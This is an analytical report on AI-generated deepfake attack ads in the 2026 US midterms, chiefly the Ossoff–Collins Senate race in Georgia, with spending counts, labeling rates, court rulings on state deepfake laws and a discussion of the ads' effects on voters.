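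That same month Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new law on election deepfakes. She found that the law violated the First Amendment, according to Hansen in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The successful plaintiffs in California and Hawaii had been humorists and platforms. Watters's decision suggests that these laws may also fail against the professional political groups that legislators most want to restrain.

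### Federal pressure on state laws

The House version of the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision in a 99–1 vote on 1 July 2025, according to Ballotpedia. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported that the department has since supported Musk's company SpaceXAI in a suit against Minnesota's ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, which is separate from the state's election law. A federal judge refused to block the ban on 4 September 2026. Satirists, platforms and a political committee, rather than the federal government, brought or won the cases against the election laws.

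## AI ads in Georgia from December 2025 to the election

Republican groups and candidates in Georgia kept making AI ads after the Collins video, and no state or federal rule prevented them. The ads used AI for narrators, scenery, songs and, in September 2026, pictures of Ossoff in a beauty salon. Most did not make an opponent appear to say invented words.

### The sportscasters

The NRSC, which had made the Schumer video, released its own digital AI ad attacking Ossoff in early December 2025. It timed the ad for the University of Georgia's appearance in the Southeastern Conference football championship. Two AI-generated sportscasters sit in front of an immigration detention facility, and one offers to introduce "the illegals on Team Ossoff." The ad then shows AI-generated clips of undocumented immigrants recently charged with or convicted of violent crimes. A column in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution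 said the sportscasters looked perfectly real and were wrong to claim that Ossoff wanted these people on his team.

The sportscasters don't seem to imitate anyone, so they aren't deepfakes. The clips of the immigrants are deepfakes if they show the actual people charged.

The NRSC disclosed its use of AI in small print at the bottom of the video and again in its press release. The next day, the conservative outlet Newsmax ran a story about the ad that didn't mention AI. The label presumably stayed on the video, but people who only read the story wouldn't have seen it. The experiments on labels tested people who were shown the label with the ad, so they provide little evidence about people who hear of an ad from a news story or a friend.

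Many voters would have needed the label. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI political ad?* reported that most of the people CBS News Atlanta interviewed after the Collins video said they couldn't tell when a political ad used AI. The station interviewed only a few people, but the detection experiments had similar results.

In the governor's race, an outside group supporting Attorney General Chris Carr used two AI "actors" in an ad against Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones without disclosing that they were AI-generated. "What's real are the facts," a spokesman for the group said. The NRSC had defended its Schumer video similarly, arguing that the content was true even though AI had made the pictures.

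### The state primaries

The AI ad that caused the most anger in the spring of 2026 came from Greg Dolezal, a state senator seeking the Republican nomination for lieutenant governor. The video, which doesn't attack an opponent, depicts Muslims invading a Georgia suburb. Armed figures terrorize a woman who resembles the actress Claire Danes in the spy series *Homeland*. The ad ends with the words "Keep Georgia Sharia free", a reference to Islamic religious law.

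Politicians in both parties condemned the ad, AJC reported. Sheikh Rahman, a Democratic state senator, called it "pathetic" on the Senate floor and demanded an apology. John F. Kennedy, a former leader of the Republicans in the state Senate and one of Dolezal's rivals for the nomination, called it "bizarre". Nabilah Parkes, a Muslim former state senator, was so angry that she dropped her campaign for insurance commissioner and ran for lieutenant governor instead. Dolezal refused to apologize, and a few weeks later he released a second ad that took the same message further without AI graphics.

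A clearer AI label would have done little to address these objections, which were about the portrayal of Muslims. A viewer who knew that the invasion was computer-generated could still have come away more afraid of Muslims. AI mainly made the ad much cheaper than hiring actors and filming an armed invasion of a suburb. The second ad shows that Dolezal didn't need AI for the message.

Rick Jackson, the billionaire founder of a health care company, used AI to promote himself. In March 2026 his campaign for governor released a four-minute AI-generated country music video about his rise from Techwood Homes, an Atlanta public housing project, to wealth and politics. His rivals mocked it. He also attacked Burt Jones with an AI ad that depicted him as the singer Johnny Cash. The ad counts as a deepfake with an invented scene, although few viewers would have taken it for real. Jackson could have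 afforded a film crew, so he probably valued the speed and novelty of AI more than the savings.

Another Republican candidate for governor, the businessman Clark Dean, used AI in a campaign tool rather than an ad. His chatbot, the Dean Machine, answered voters' questions about his positions. When someone asked it to be honest about his low poll numbers, it replied that he could live with losing if he had made his case honestly. Dean lost the primary.

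### Collins wins the nomination

Collins finished first in the Senate primary on 19 May with 40.5 percent of the vote, short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. He beat Dooley in the runoff on 16 June with 55.5 percent. Trump endorsed Collins two days before the runoff, after early voting had ended, according to The Current's *Collins wins fight to face Ossoff in November* (2026). Governor Brian Kemp had campaigned hard for Dooley, arguing that he was more likely to beat Ossoff. Dooley's campaign had made a similar argument in November when it criticized the deepfake.

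FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia runoff results* reported that Jackson and Dolezal won their runoffs on the same day. Three Republicans who had used AI ads won major nominations, so Republican voters didn't treat the technology as disqualifying. But Carr lost despite the AI ad his supporters had made, and too many other factors affected these races for anyone to credit AI with the victories.

### The salon ads

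The September ads grew out of a report about campaign spending. *Jon Ossoff Spends Thousands on 'Makeup Services' From Artist* (Ross, 2026), published on 23 July by the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reported that Ossoff's campaign had paid the makeup artist Stephanie Ponder $2,887 since February, most recently $900 on 10 June. No other federal candidate had reported spending as much on makeup that year. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had reported $1,837.93 for hair and makeup, and Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan $320.

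The Senate Leadership Fund turned the report into an ad, released on 4 September. A burly actor on a forklift complains that Ossoff spends more on hair and makeup than any other Washington politician, "even more than the ladies". He calls Ossoff a "phony" and a "pretty boy" who should "put down the mascara and join the real world". Between these lines, the ad shows AI-generated images of Ossoff getting a manicure, a facial and a blow-dry. The group posted the ad on several social media platforms and planned to show it during college football games, according to *Ossoff makeup ads hint of Collins’ flagging foundation* (Torpy, 2026). Torpy, a columnist for the Atlanta newspaper, thought the message was that Ossoff was unmanly.

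The spending claim has a reasonable basis, although the comparison depends on how campaigns describe their payments. A campaign whose video company hires the makeup artist might not report a separate makeup expense. The records show payments for makeup, not for manicures or facials. Makeup accounted for about $2.30 of every $100,000 of the nearly $126 million that Ossoff's campaign had spent by mid-October.

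Makeup is also routine for people on television. Torpy recalled that Richard Nixon turned down a makeup artist before his 1960 debate with John F. Kennedy and looked ill on screen. Torpy asked the Collins campaign what foundation Collins used, if any, and got no reply. Ossoff's campaign told him the senator was facing a desperate opponent.

The actor also says that Ossoff "voted to raise taxes by two grand, and to tax overtime too", Buis reported. This presumably refers to Ossoff's vote against Trump's 2025 tax law, which extended expiring tax cuts and created a deduction for overtime pay. Campaigns in both parties have long described votes against tax cuts as votes for tax increases, though the two are not quite the same.

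### Ossoff's reply and the mockery

A reporter asked Ossoff about the ad at a virtual news conference on the day it came out. He called the use of AI in such ads "a slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate". He said the ad should come down immediately and that Collins should condemn it, according to the rough transcript from Grabien. He then turned to the ethics investigation into Collins's office and questions about whether Collins's business had paid a neo-Nazi propagandist.

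Collins doesn't appear to have condemned the ad. As a candidate, he couldn't make a super PAC withdraw it, but he could have criticized it publicly. By 15 September the Senate Leadership Fund had followed up with another ad, which mocked Ossoff's vanity. Sam J. (2026), in *He Feels Pretty! Jon Ossoff Wanted Ad About His 'Makeup Budget' GONE*, a post on the conservative site Twitchy, called it "a DOOZY". The next day Arama (2026), in *Hilarious*, a RedState article, said that Ossoff had flipped out over the ad. Twitchy and RedState both belong to Townhall Media, so these two headlines are weak evidence of how widely conservatives shared the joke.

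The critics had a point, because "the destruction of truth" overstates the harm done by pictures of a manicure. But mocking Ossoff as vain didn't answer his complaint that the pictures were fake. His demand also drew more attention to the makeup story, as complaints about attack ads often do.

### How the salon ad differed from the Collins video

Both attacks were Republican deepfakes of Ossoff, but they had little else in common.

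| | Collins video | Salon ad |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 10 November 2025 | 4 September 2026 |
| Sponsor | The Collins campaign | Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC |
| Where it ran | X | Social media and television |
| Kind of deepfake | Invented words | Invented scene |
| AI label | Small, and hidden by the caption on phones | None reported |
| Factual basis | A real vote, with an invented motive | Real makeup payments, with invented salon visits |

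Buis and Torpy both described the AI images in the salon ad, but neither mentioned a label, which Georgia law didn't require. Reporters had noted the labels on the Collins video and the sportscaster ad, so the salon ad probably had none, or one small enough to miss.

The Collins video was more deceptive than the super PAC's ad. The ad's salon images could mislead viewers into thinking that Ossoff went for facials, though his campaign did pay for makeup. The Collins video could make them think that a senator had admitted not caring whether poor people could eat. The ad also had a forklift driver make the accusations, while the Collins video presented them as Ossoff's own words. However, the Collins campaign probably did better at labeling its video than the super PAC did with its ad.

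### Did Collins release more deepfakes?

In his reply, Ossoff accused Collins of using "deepfake videos", in the plural, but reporters seem to have found only the video from November 2025. AJC's May 2026 survey of AI in Georgia campaigns described that video and attributed the later AI attacks on Ossoff to outside groups. On election night, Radcliffe also mentioned a single AI-generated video from the Collins campaign.

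Ossoff was probably speaking loosely, since in the same answer he used the plural for the salon ad, complaining of "videos used to fabricate political advertising". Still, the Collins campaign had promised to keep using every method the law permitted, and its staff ran their own account on X, so a minor deepfake there could have gone unnoticed. A claim that Collins made a series of deepfakes would require evidence of a second one.

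### Ossoff's pledge and his own ads

Ossoff appears to have kept his promise not to make misleading deepfakes of his opponents. Nobody has reported that his campaign made one of Collins. Buis, who criticized Ossoff's ads at some length for a conservative outlet, had good reason to mention one but didn't.

She complained that Ossoff had used Collins's real words out of context. In a 2025 radio interview, Collins argued that Trump's tax cuts would help people "get off of Medicaid, get off of Social Security" and go back to work. Two Ossoff ads turned this into a claim that Collins "wants to push you off Social Security". Buis reported that fact-checkers objected to the missing context, since Collins was talking about making work more attractive. But Collins did name Social Security as something people would leave, so much of the dispute is over the word "push".

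An ad released on 17 June, the day after the runoff, distorted Collins's meaning more clearly. According to the ad, Collins had "admitted" that Trump was in the federal government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in 2019. It played a recording of Collins saying, "Yeah, I'm sure he's in there." Brasch (2026) reported the rest of his answer in *Did Mike Collins ‘admit’ that Trump was in the Epstein files?*, a fact-check for PolitiFact. Collins went on to say that Trump "was the one telling the FBI about it" and had thrown Epstein out of his Mar-a-Lago club. The ad cut that part, which made a defense of Trump sound like an accusation. PolitiFact rated the ad's claim Mostly False.

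None of this broke the pledge, which covered only deepfakes. The distinction Trevor Potter drew at the 2023 Senate hearing also favors Ossoff, because Collins really said the words and his campaign could point to the full recording, which doesn't exist for an invented quotation. But many viewers of the Epstein ad probably never heard the rest of the answer. They could have been as misinformed about Collins as Murphy's friend was about Ossoff, and hearing Collins's real voice may have made them more confident.

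When announcing the pledge, Ossoff's campaign had said that Georgians don't take well to people who lie to them, which makes the Epstein ad look hypocritical. Collins also made false claims without using AI. In July 2026, he posted on X that Ossoff had voted against the Laken Riley Act, an immigration detention law, and PolitiFact rated the claim False.

### The polls

When CBS News covered the deepfake in November 2025, its headline called the race tight, in line with two earlier polls. A TIPP poll that summer gave Ossoff a one-point lead, and a Quantus Insights poll in September had him and Collins tied at 38 percent. By August 2026, Ossoff led in every major public poll, according to *Jon Ossoff wants more than a win against Mike Collins* (Bluestein, 2026). By then, Jordan Fuchs, a veteran Republican strategist, said she had seen "amazing recoveries" but didn't expect one from Collins.

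| Poll or result | Ossoff | Collins | Ossoff's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus Insights, September 2025 | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Emerson College, February to March 2026 | 48% | 43% | 5 |
| InsiderAdvantage, 16–17 August 2026 | 50% | 43% | 7 |
| InsiderAdvantage, 22–23 September 2026 | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| InsiderAdvantage, 31 October to 2 November 2026 | 53% | 46% | 7 |
| Election result, 3 November 2026 | 59% | 41% | 18 |

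These polls show no sign that the deepfakes hurt Ossoff, but they are a poor test. Quantus and Emerson polled five months apart and used different methods, so their polls could have missed a brief drop after the Collins video. InsiderAdvantage's polls are a better guide to the salon ad's effect because it took one shortly before the ad and another about three weeks after. Ossoff's lead grew by one point between them, which is well within the margin of error, and the polls could easily have missed an effect of two or three points in either direction.

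### The money

By 14 October Ossoff had raised $136.6 million, about 13 times Collins's $10.7 million. The fake Ossoff had joked about his fundraisers in New York and California, and Buis wrote that most of his money came from California. Her own figures don't support that. They show $7.3 million from California and $3.6 million from New York, together about 11 percent of the more than $98 million raised since 2021. The state figures may leave out small donations, so the true share could be higher.

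Collins depended on outside groups to close the gap. Around the time of the runoff, Republicans were planning to spend $44 million on the race, according to KSL's *Trump-endorsed Mike Collins wins Georgia primary for Senate, to face Jon Ossoff*. Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) reported in *Georgia U.S. Senate race is slipping off the GOP radar* that national Republican groups eventually pledged nearly $60 million but had spent only a fraction of it by 18 September. John Cornyn, a Republican senator and former head of the NRSC, said that Georgia looked "pretty close to done". Collins's allies pointed to a new $2.1 million ad purchase by the Senate Leadership Fund as proof that the race was still competitive. The party later moved resources out of the state.

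The salon ads came from the Senate Leadership Fund, which was spending much less in Georgia than Republicans had promised. Torpy compared the ads to a wild punch from a flailing candidate. The fund hired an actor and a forklift and could have afforded a film crew, unlike a campaign with little money, which cheap AI images would have suited.

### The result

Ossoff won by 2,469,059 votes to 1,713,673, or 59.0 to 41.0 percent. Mitchell (2026), in *U.S. Sen. Jon Ossoff cruises to reelection over Republican Mike Collins*, called the race "a walk in the park" for him. His 18-point margin was almost twice his average lead in the final polls.

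The election result doesn't show whether the AI ads failed or backfired, because nobody knows how Georgians would otherwise have voted. Without the ads, Collins might have lost by a slightly larger or smaller margin. But the ads didn't come close to winning him the seat, since almost 378,000 people would have had to switch from Ossoff to Collins to change the winner.

Any of several other stories about Collins could have lost him more votes than the deepfake his campaign posted on X the year before the election. House investigators were looking into claims that his office had paid an aide's girlfriend for work she didn't do. Collins called the claims "bogus". Bluestein reported that Collins's son-in-law had posted antisemitic propaganda and Nazi imagery online. Collins said he didn't share such views and condemned hate speech. Less than two weeks before the election, CNN reported that Collins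 had joked about pushing Nancy Pelosi off an airplane and hanging other political leaders, according to Dixon.

Democrats also won every statewide constitutional office in Georgia for the first time since 1990. In exit polls, 61 percent of the state's voters disapproved of Trump's performance as president, and nine in ten of those voters chose Ossoff.

Comparing Collins with other Republicans on the ballot doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. Jackson lost the governor's race by about 9 points and Dolezal lost the lieutenant governor's race by about 12, and both had used AI ads. Collins did worse than either of them, but he was the only one of the three running against an incumbent, and he was outspent by about 12 to 1. The Senate Leadership Fund could have measured the salon ad's effect by showing it in randomly chosen television markets and comparing how opinions of Ossoff changed there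 and in other markets. If it ran such a test, it hasn't published the results.

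## AI attack ads across the 2026 midterms

Ossoff was one of many candidates whom political advertisers imitated with AI in the 2026 campaign. The fullest record of these ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising. Its first count, published in late May, found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI and $19.7 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Twenty of the 33 had first run since the beginning of April. By early September the group had found 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). Its third count, through 11 October, reached 220 ads and at least $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

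After the election, Deck (2026) cited a higher figure from Poynter, a journalism institute, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, but did not say who had calculated it. The figure may be Wesleyan's final total, since an extra $50 million in the last three weeks would fit the earlier growth.

Deck added that the sum was more than 3,000 times what campaigns had spent on such ads in the 2024 cycle. That would put the 2024 total at about $60,000, less than many single ads cost to air. The multiple is close to meaningless because so few people were looking for AI ads in 2024, though the ads certainly became far more common.

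Spending on all political ads in the midterms had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $187 million spent on AI ads was between 2 and 3 percent of that total.

### How the project finds AI ads

The researchers look for AI ads by following news reports, searching for ads that carry an AI label, and having coders watch the ads in the group's own database for signs of AI. The team then confirms the ads its coders have flagged. For each ad, it takes a spending estimate from AdImpact, which monitors political advertising on television, streaming services and websites. The totals mostly reflect how widely AI ads ran, because most of the money paid for airtime and online placement rather than production.

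The group says its totals are undercounts because nobody can reliably tell whether an ad used AI, and federal law doesn't require a label. Michael Franz, one of its directors, said the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. As an example of an obvious one, he cited an ad from the race for governor of Maine that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. An AI-generated street or crowd behind a real candidate would be much harder to spot.

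The totals also leave out videos that nobody paid to promote, such as deepfakes of an opponent that a campaign only posts on its own accounts. The Collins video seems to have been an ordinary post on X, in which case it isn't among the 220 ads.

Many of the 220 ads may not be deepfakes, because the project counts any ad that used AI, including ads with invented people, such as the NRSC's sportscasters. The $137 million is a minimum for spending on AI-generated ads, but advertisers may have spent less than that on fakes of real people.

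### How many ads carried a label

The share of ads with no AI label rose from 52 percent in May to 69 percent by September and more than 70 percent in October, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. A change in how the project found its ads could have produced much of the rise, though campaigns may also have given up on labels over the summer. The project's coders had only just started work in May, so the first count relied heavily on news reports and on label searches, which can only find labeled ads. Once the coders were watching everything else, they were bound to find more ads without labels.

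The same problem probably makes even the later figures too low. In September the project had found about 51 labeled ads and 113 unlabeled ones, so 69 percent lacked a label. If, for illustration, it had caught nine in ten of the labeled ads but only half of the unlabeled ones, the true totals would have been about 57 and 226, and 80 percent would have lacked a label. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but there is no obvious reason why unlabeled ads would be easier to find.

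Unlabeled ads made up 69 percent of the ads in September but 78 percent of the spending, or roughly $550,000 per unlabeled ad and $345,000 per labeled one. A voter who saw an AI ad was therefore less likely to see a label than the count of ads suggests.

In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, project directors Franz and Ridout (2026) blame much of this on the patchwork of state rules, under which many ads disclose nothing. Some campaigns label their ads voluntarily, as Collins did. Democrats wanted to make disclosure mandatory if they won back Congress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

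### Why most of the ads were Republican

Republicans and their allies sponsored most of the AI ads in every count.

| | May | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads found | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| Spending | $19.7 million | just under $80 million | at least $137 million |
| Republican or conservative share of ads | 70% | 80% | more than 80% |
| Republican or conservative share of spending | not reported | 83% | 88% |
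| Ads without an AI label | 52% | 69% | more than 70% |

The October shares come from Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, and from EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). Deck's post-election item put the Republican share of ads at 90 percent. Democratic sponsors accounted for 18 percent of the ads in May and 11 percent in September, and independents and issue groups made up the rest.

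Republicans also spent more than Democrats on Senate advertising in the fall, but not by enough to explain the gap in spending on AI ads. In the two weeks to 11 October, ads for Republican Senate candidates cost $267 million and ads for Democrats cost $196 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Republicans therefore accounted for 58 percent of the two parties' spending, far below their share of spending on AI ads.

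The search method may exaggerate the difference between the parties a little, because reporters write about striking deepfakes, most of which were Republican, and could miss a Democratic ad with an AI-generated background. But Democratic strategists also described a difference, and Axios found in April that the party was, with few exceptions, not using AI in ads. Many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and about what AI would do to their jobs. Republican strategists were by then using AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war, and one expected AI agents to call voters and try to persuade them.

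Republican voters may also be more tolerant of AI ads. They are somewhat less skeptical of AI than Americans in general, according to polling in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, although more of them call it mostly bad (27 percent) than mostly good (22 percent). Republicans also relied more than Democrats on outside groups such as super PACs, which have less to lose from an ad that voters dislike because their names aren't on the ballot and few voters would recognize them.

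### The fakes of James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democrat who ran for the Senate in Texas, was probably the most imitated candidate outside Georgia. Three Republican or conservative sponsors made deepfakes of him.

The NRSC went first, in March 2026, with an ad in which a realistic fake Talarico reads out social media posts that the real one wrote years ago. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the words "AI-generated" appeared in the lower right-hand corner in a font that was easy to miss. The NRSC had used the same method on Schumer five months earlier, and it could again defend the ad by arguing that the quotes were real.

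That defense is weaker for old posts than for a recent interview. A narrator who reads out a post from years ago leaves open whether its author still believes it, but when Talarico himself seems to read it to the camera, he appears to stand by it today. The post gives no evidence that he does. Voters have a legitimate interest in what a candidate used to write, but a dated screenshot would have served them better.

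The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, paid six figures for a campaign in which a deepfake of Talarico in a dress sings a 15-second parody of "My Favorite Things". Like the Collins video, the ad has its target say invented words, but hardly anyone could have mistaken it for a real recording.

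Another of the group's ads shows Talarico sweeping in front of a border fence and rolling out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome" while men with tattoos and guns cheer. In the PolitiFact article *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, Tuquero (2026) objected that these ads misrepresented his positions, some by using real statements without their context. The same objection would apply to an ad with actors, and an AI label wouldn't have addressed it.

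PolitiFact reported that the group's AI ads had received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. Each appearance of an ad on a screen counts as one impression, so fewer people than that saw the ads, and probably fewer still watched one to the end. Texas bans certain deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so the ban did not apply to the ads in June.

The third sponsor was Ken Paxton, the state attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, who had already used a deepfake to win his nomination.

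### Paxton, Cornyn and the dancing senator

In January 2026, Paxton's campaign released a 40-second ad attacking Senator John Cornyn, the incumbent he was challenging in the Republican primary. It shows Cornyn dancing the "Senate Swing" and the "Washington Waltz" with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat who was also running for the seat. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* called the clip obviously fabricated and noted that it still carried a disclosure in small print. The ad's message, that Cornyn is too friendly with Democrats, is an ordinary one in a Republican primary.

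Cornyn's campaign used AI against Paxton too, pairing a parody of the B-52s' "Love Shack" with images of an animated Paxton engaged in corruption and adultery. The band said it had not given permission and called the use of its song "tasteless and illegal", according to The Daily Signal's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns*. Cornyn's campaign declined to comment on its use of AI, and Paxton's did not immediately respond. Because each side was imitating the other, neither was in a good position to complain. Von Haessler, the Atlanta radio host, had predicted this kind of escalation when he criticized the Collins video.

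The Texas Tribune (2026) described AI as a routine tool of mockery by the primaries. A bill in the previous year's legislature would have required a disclosure in political ads that used AI or substantially altered real images. Paxton beat Cornyn in the runoff on 26 May.

### A birthday party in Ohio

In Ohio, a Republican super PAC used AI in an April 2026 ad attacking Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who was trying to return to the Senate after losing his seat in 2024. In the ad, a lifelike Brown lingers at the end of a birthday party, stabs at a half-eaten sheet cake and pockets a noisemaker. "Ugh, he just won't leave," a woman tells her husband, and a narrator concludes, "Party's over, Sherrod." *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) described the ad as an example of what campaigns can now make quickly and cheaply.

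This scene is also invented, and it looks more realistic than the Collins video, but it is less troubling. A viewer who took it literally would be misled only into thinking that Brown stays too long at parties. Overstaying the party is a joking metaphor for Brown's long career, and a cartoonist could have drawn the same scene.

Candidates for governor used the technique as well. Stacy Garrity, the Republican who ran against Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, made a fake of Shapiro.

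### Democrats who used AI

At least two well-known Democrats had made AI videos before Collins did. One was Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York, who ran for mayor of New York City as an independent in 2025 and briefly posted a deepfake ad against Zohran Mamdani, the Democratic nominee and eventual winner. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) reported that the ad used racist stereotypes and that Cuomo deleted it. Collins faced similar criticism a few weeks later, but he left his video up and promised more.

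Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, promoted himself with a largely AI-generated video. In it, his likeness boxes Donald Trump while a narrator says Gottheimer has been "fighting for people all his life". *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) includes the video among its examples from the midterms but calls Gottheimer a candidate for governor, which he was in 2025, so the video must be older than the article suggests. The video is a deepfake of Trump in an invented scene, though viewers are unlikely to mistake it for news.

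Neither example is a Democratic ad from the midterms comparable to the Collins video. Such ads may exist, since Wesleyan's September count included about 18 AI ads with Democratic sponsors. Those sponsors spent roughly $11 million on them, or about $600,000 an ad, slightly more per ad than Republicans spent.

### Why campaigns use them

The usual explanation for AI ads is that they save money. A consultant named Sweet told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that AI was about "efficiency" and "cost", especially for a small campaign that needs a steady supply of digital ads but has no $200,000 production budget. This fits an online post like Collins's well. It explains less about the ads in Wesleyan's count, which cost an average of more than $600,000 each to run, because a sponsor with that much to spend on airtime could usually have paid for a film crew.

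Such sponsors gain more from speed and from being able to show anything. AI lets Republicans put an opponent next to a figure their voters dislike, such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times article quoted by Political Wire. If an actor played Sherrod Brown at a party, viewers would know it wasn't him. One expert told PolitiFact that falsehoods like those about Talarico would once have needed "a full movie studio", and that few candidates would have gone to that trouble for something viewers could still easily recognize as fake.

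Another benefit of AI attack ads is news coverage. The Collins campaign got a newspaper column and television coverage for a clip that probably cost very little. EconoTimes reports that a federal filing lists $92,187.50 in spending against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Michigan and was the target of another AI ad. Advertisers spent almost $50 million on that race in two weeks in the fall. Spending of less than $100,000 would ordinarily have gone unnoticed, but national coverage of AI ads included the attack on El-Sayed. This benefit should shrink as the ads become familiar and reporters find them less newsworthy.

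Campaigns also had less to fear than in 2024. The American Prospect (2026) reported that operatives had worried then about a public backlash if they used AI openly or were caught using it secretly. Fakes were easier to spot in 2024 because of details such as hands with too many fingers. By spring 2026, the White House, the NRSC and several candidates had published deepfakes without obvious consequences. Meta and X had meanwhile replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users.

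Looking ahead to the 2026 midterms, the Republican consultant David Kanevsky told NOTUS that AI wouldn't "show up in ways that voters see in their advertising" and would mostly make consultants more efficient.

### Where the Collins video fits

Collins was an early user of deepfakes against political opponents, but others came before him. The NRSC released its Schumer video 24 days before his. Cuomo's ad also came earlier, since New Yorkers voted on 4 November 2025. John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, had also already staged a debate with an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him. The AJC described Collins as the first major candidate to use a deepfake against an opponent, but that is true only in Georgia.

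| Released | Sponsor | Person imitated | Kind of deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | NRSC | Schumer | Synthetic reading of a real quote |
| November 2025 | Collins campaign | Ossoff | Invented words |
| January 2026 | Paxton campaign | Cornyn | Invented scene |
| March 2026 | NRSC | Talarico | Synthetic reading of real quotes |
| April 2026 | Republican super PAC | Brown | Invented scene |
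| By June 2026 | Citizens for Sanity | Talarico | Invented words and invented scenes |
| September 2026 | Senate Leadership Fund | Ossoff | Invented scene |

Several features of the Collins video became common in later ads. Sponsors again used AI mainly to attack, and the Washington Examiner found that by June ads used AI for almost nothing else. Sponsors often started with something real, such as a vote or an old post, and used AI to create the damaging part. When they added a label, it was usually small.

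None of the best-known later ads repeated the Collins ad's most objectionable feature, a realistic candidate looking into the camera and calmly confessing to something he had never said. Most put their targets in silly situations or had them read their own real words. The one other prominent ad with invented words had a man in a dress sing them. These are only a handful of more than 200 ads, so a duller deepfake of the Collins type could easily have escaped notice. But the pattern makes sense, because an invented scene does much of the same damage and is easier to defend as a joke.

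There is also no good evidence that other campaigns copied Collins. Bookman had warned in 2025 that they would if voters didn't punish Collins, and deepfakes did multiply afterwards. But the NRSC and the White House had set the same example earlier and to a much larger audience, and the tools kept improving. There would probably have been about as many AI ads in 2026 if Collins had never posted his.

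### What the ads did to the vote

The first assessments of AI ads after the election were unfavorable. Javaid (2026), in the NPR story *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, noted that Talarico had been one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won anyway. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try, though they have a professional interest in saying so because their clients paid for the ads. Amos (2026), in the CalMatters commentary *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, also questioned whether the spending had been effective.

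The election results can't establish that AI ads "didn't sway voters." Republicans sponsored 80 to 90 percent of the ads and had a terrible election, so most of the ads' targets would have won whether the ads helped Republicans, hurt them or did nothing. Talarico's and Ossoff's victories would be expected in all three cases. But some people feared that a few good deepfakes could decide any race they were used in, and these victories do rule that out.

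The small scale of the ads makes an effect even harder to see. If AI ads received 2.7 percent of all advertising money and persuaded twice as many people per dollar as ordinary ads, advertising as a whole would have persuaded only 2.7 percent more people than if every ad had been ordinary. That difference would be too small to detect in election returns or polls. The effect could have been larger in a state like Texas, where several sponsors attacked the same man, but more money was spent on everything else there too.

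Georgia's result is no easier to interpret. From 12 to 25 October, 93 percent of the money spent on Senate ads there supported Ossoff, according to the Wesleyan group. Estimating how much the salon ads affected his margin would first require subtracting the effect of that spending.

Surveys offer some evidence that AI ads put people off, but an ad can still affect people who dislike it. In a Marist poll in March 2026, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reported on a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. Voters have also told pollsters for decades that they dislike negative ads, yet campaigns still run them. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine,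 said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that a fake can leave "negative emotions" about a politician even in viewers who know it is fake. The experiment with the fake Nancy Pelosi had found the same effect.

A randomized test could isolate the effect of AI footage by comparing two versions of one ad, one with AI footage of the opponent and one with photographs and a narrator. Some sponsors of the 220 ads may have run such tests, but they would have little reason to share the results with their opponents.

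Votes are also the wrong measure of one harm, the loss of trust in genuine material. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that a bigger danger than AI duping people is that dishonest politicians can now dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, said that constant vigilance is tiring and that people may come to assume everything is fake until proven otherwise. If some voters began to assume this in 2026, it would have hurt honest candidates in both parties, including those who won.
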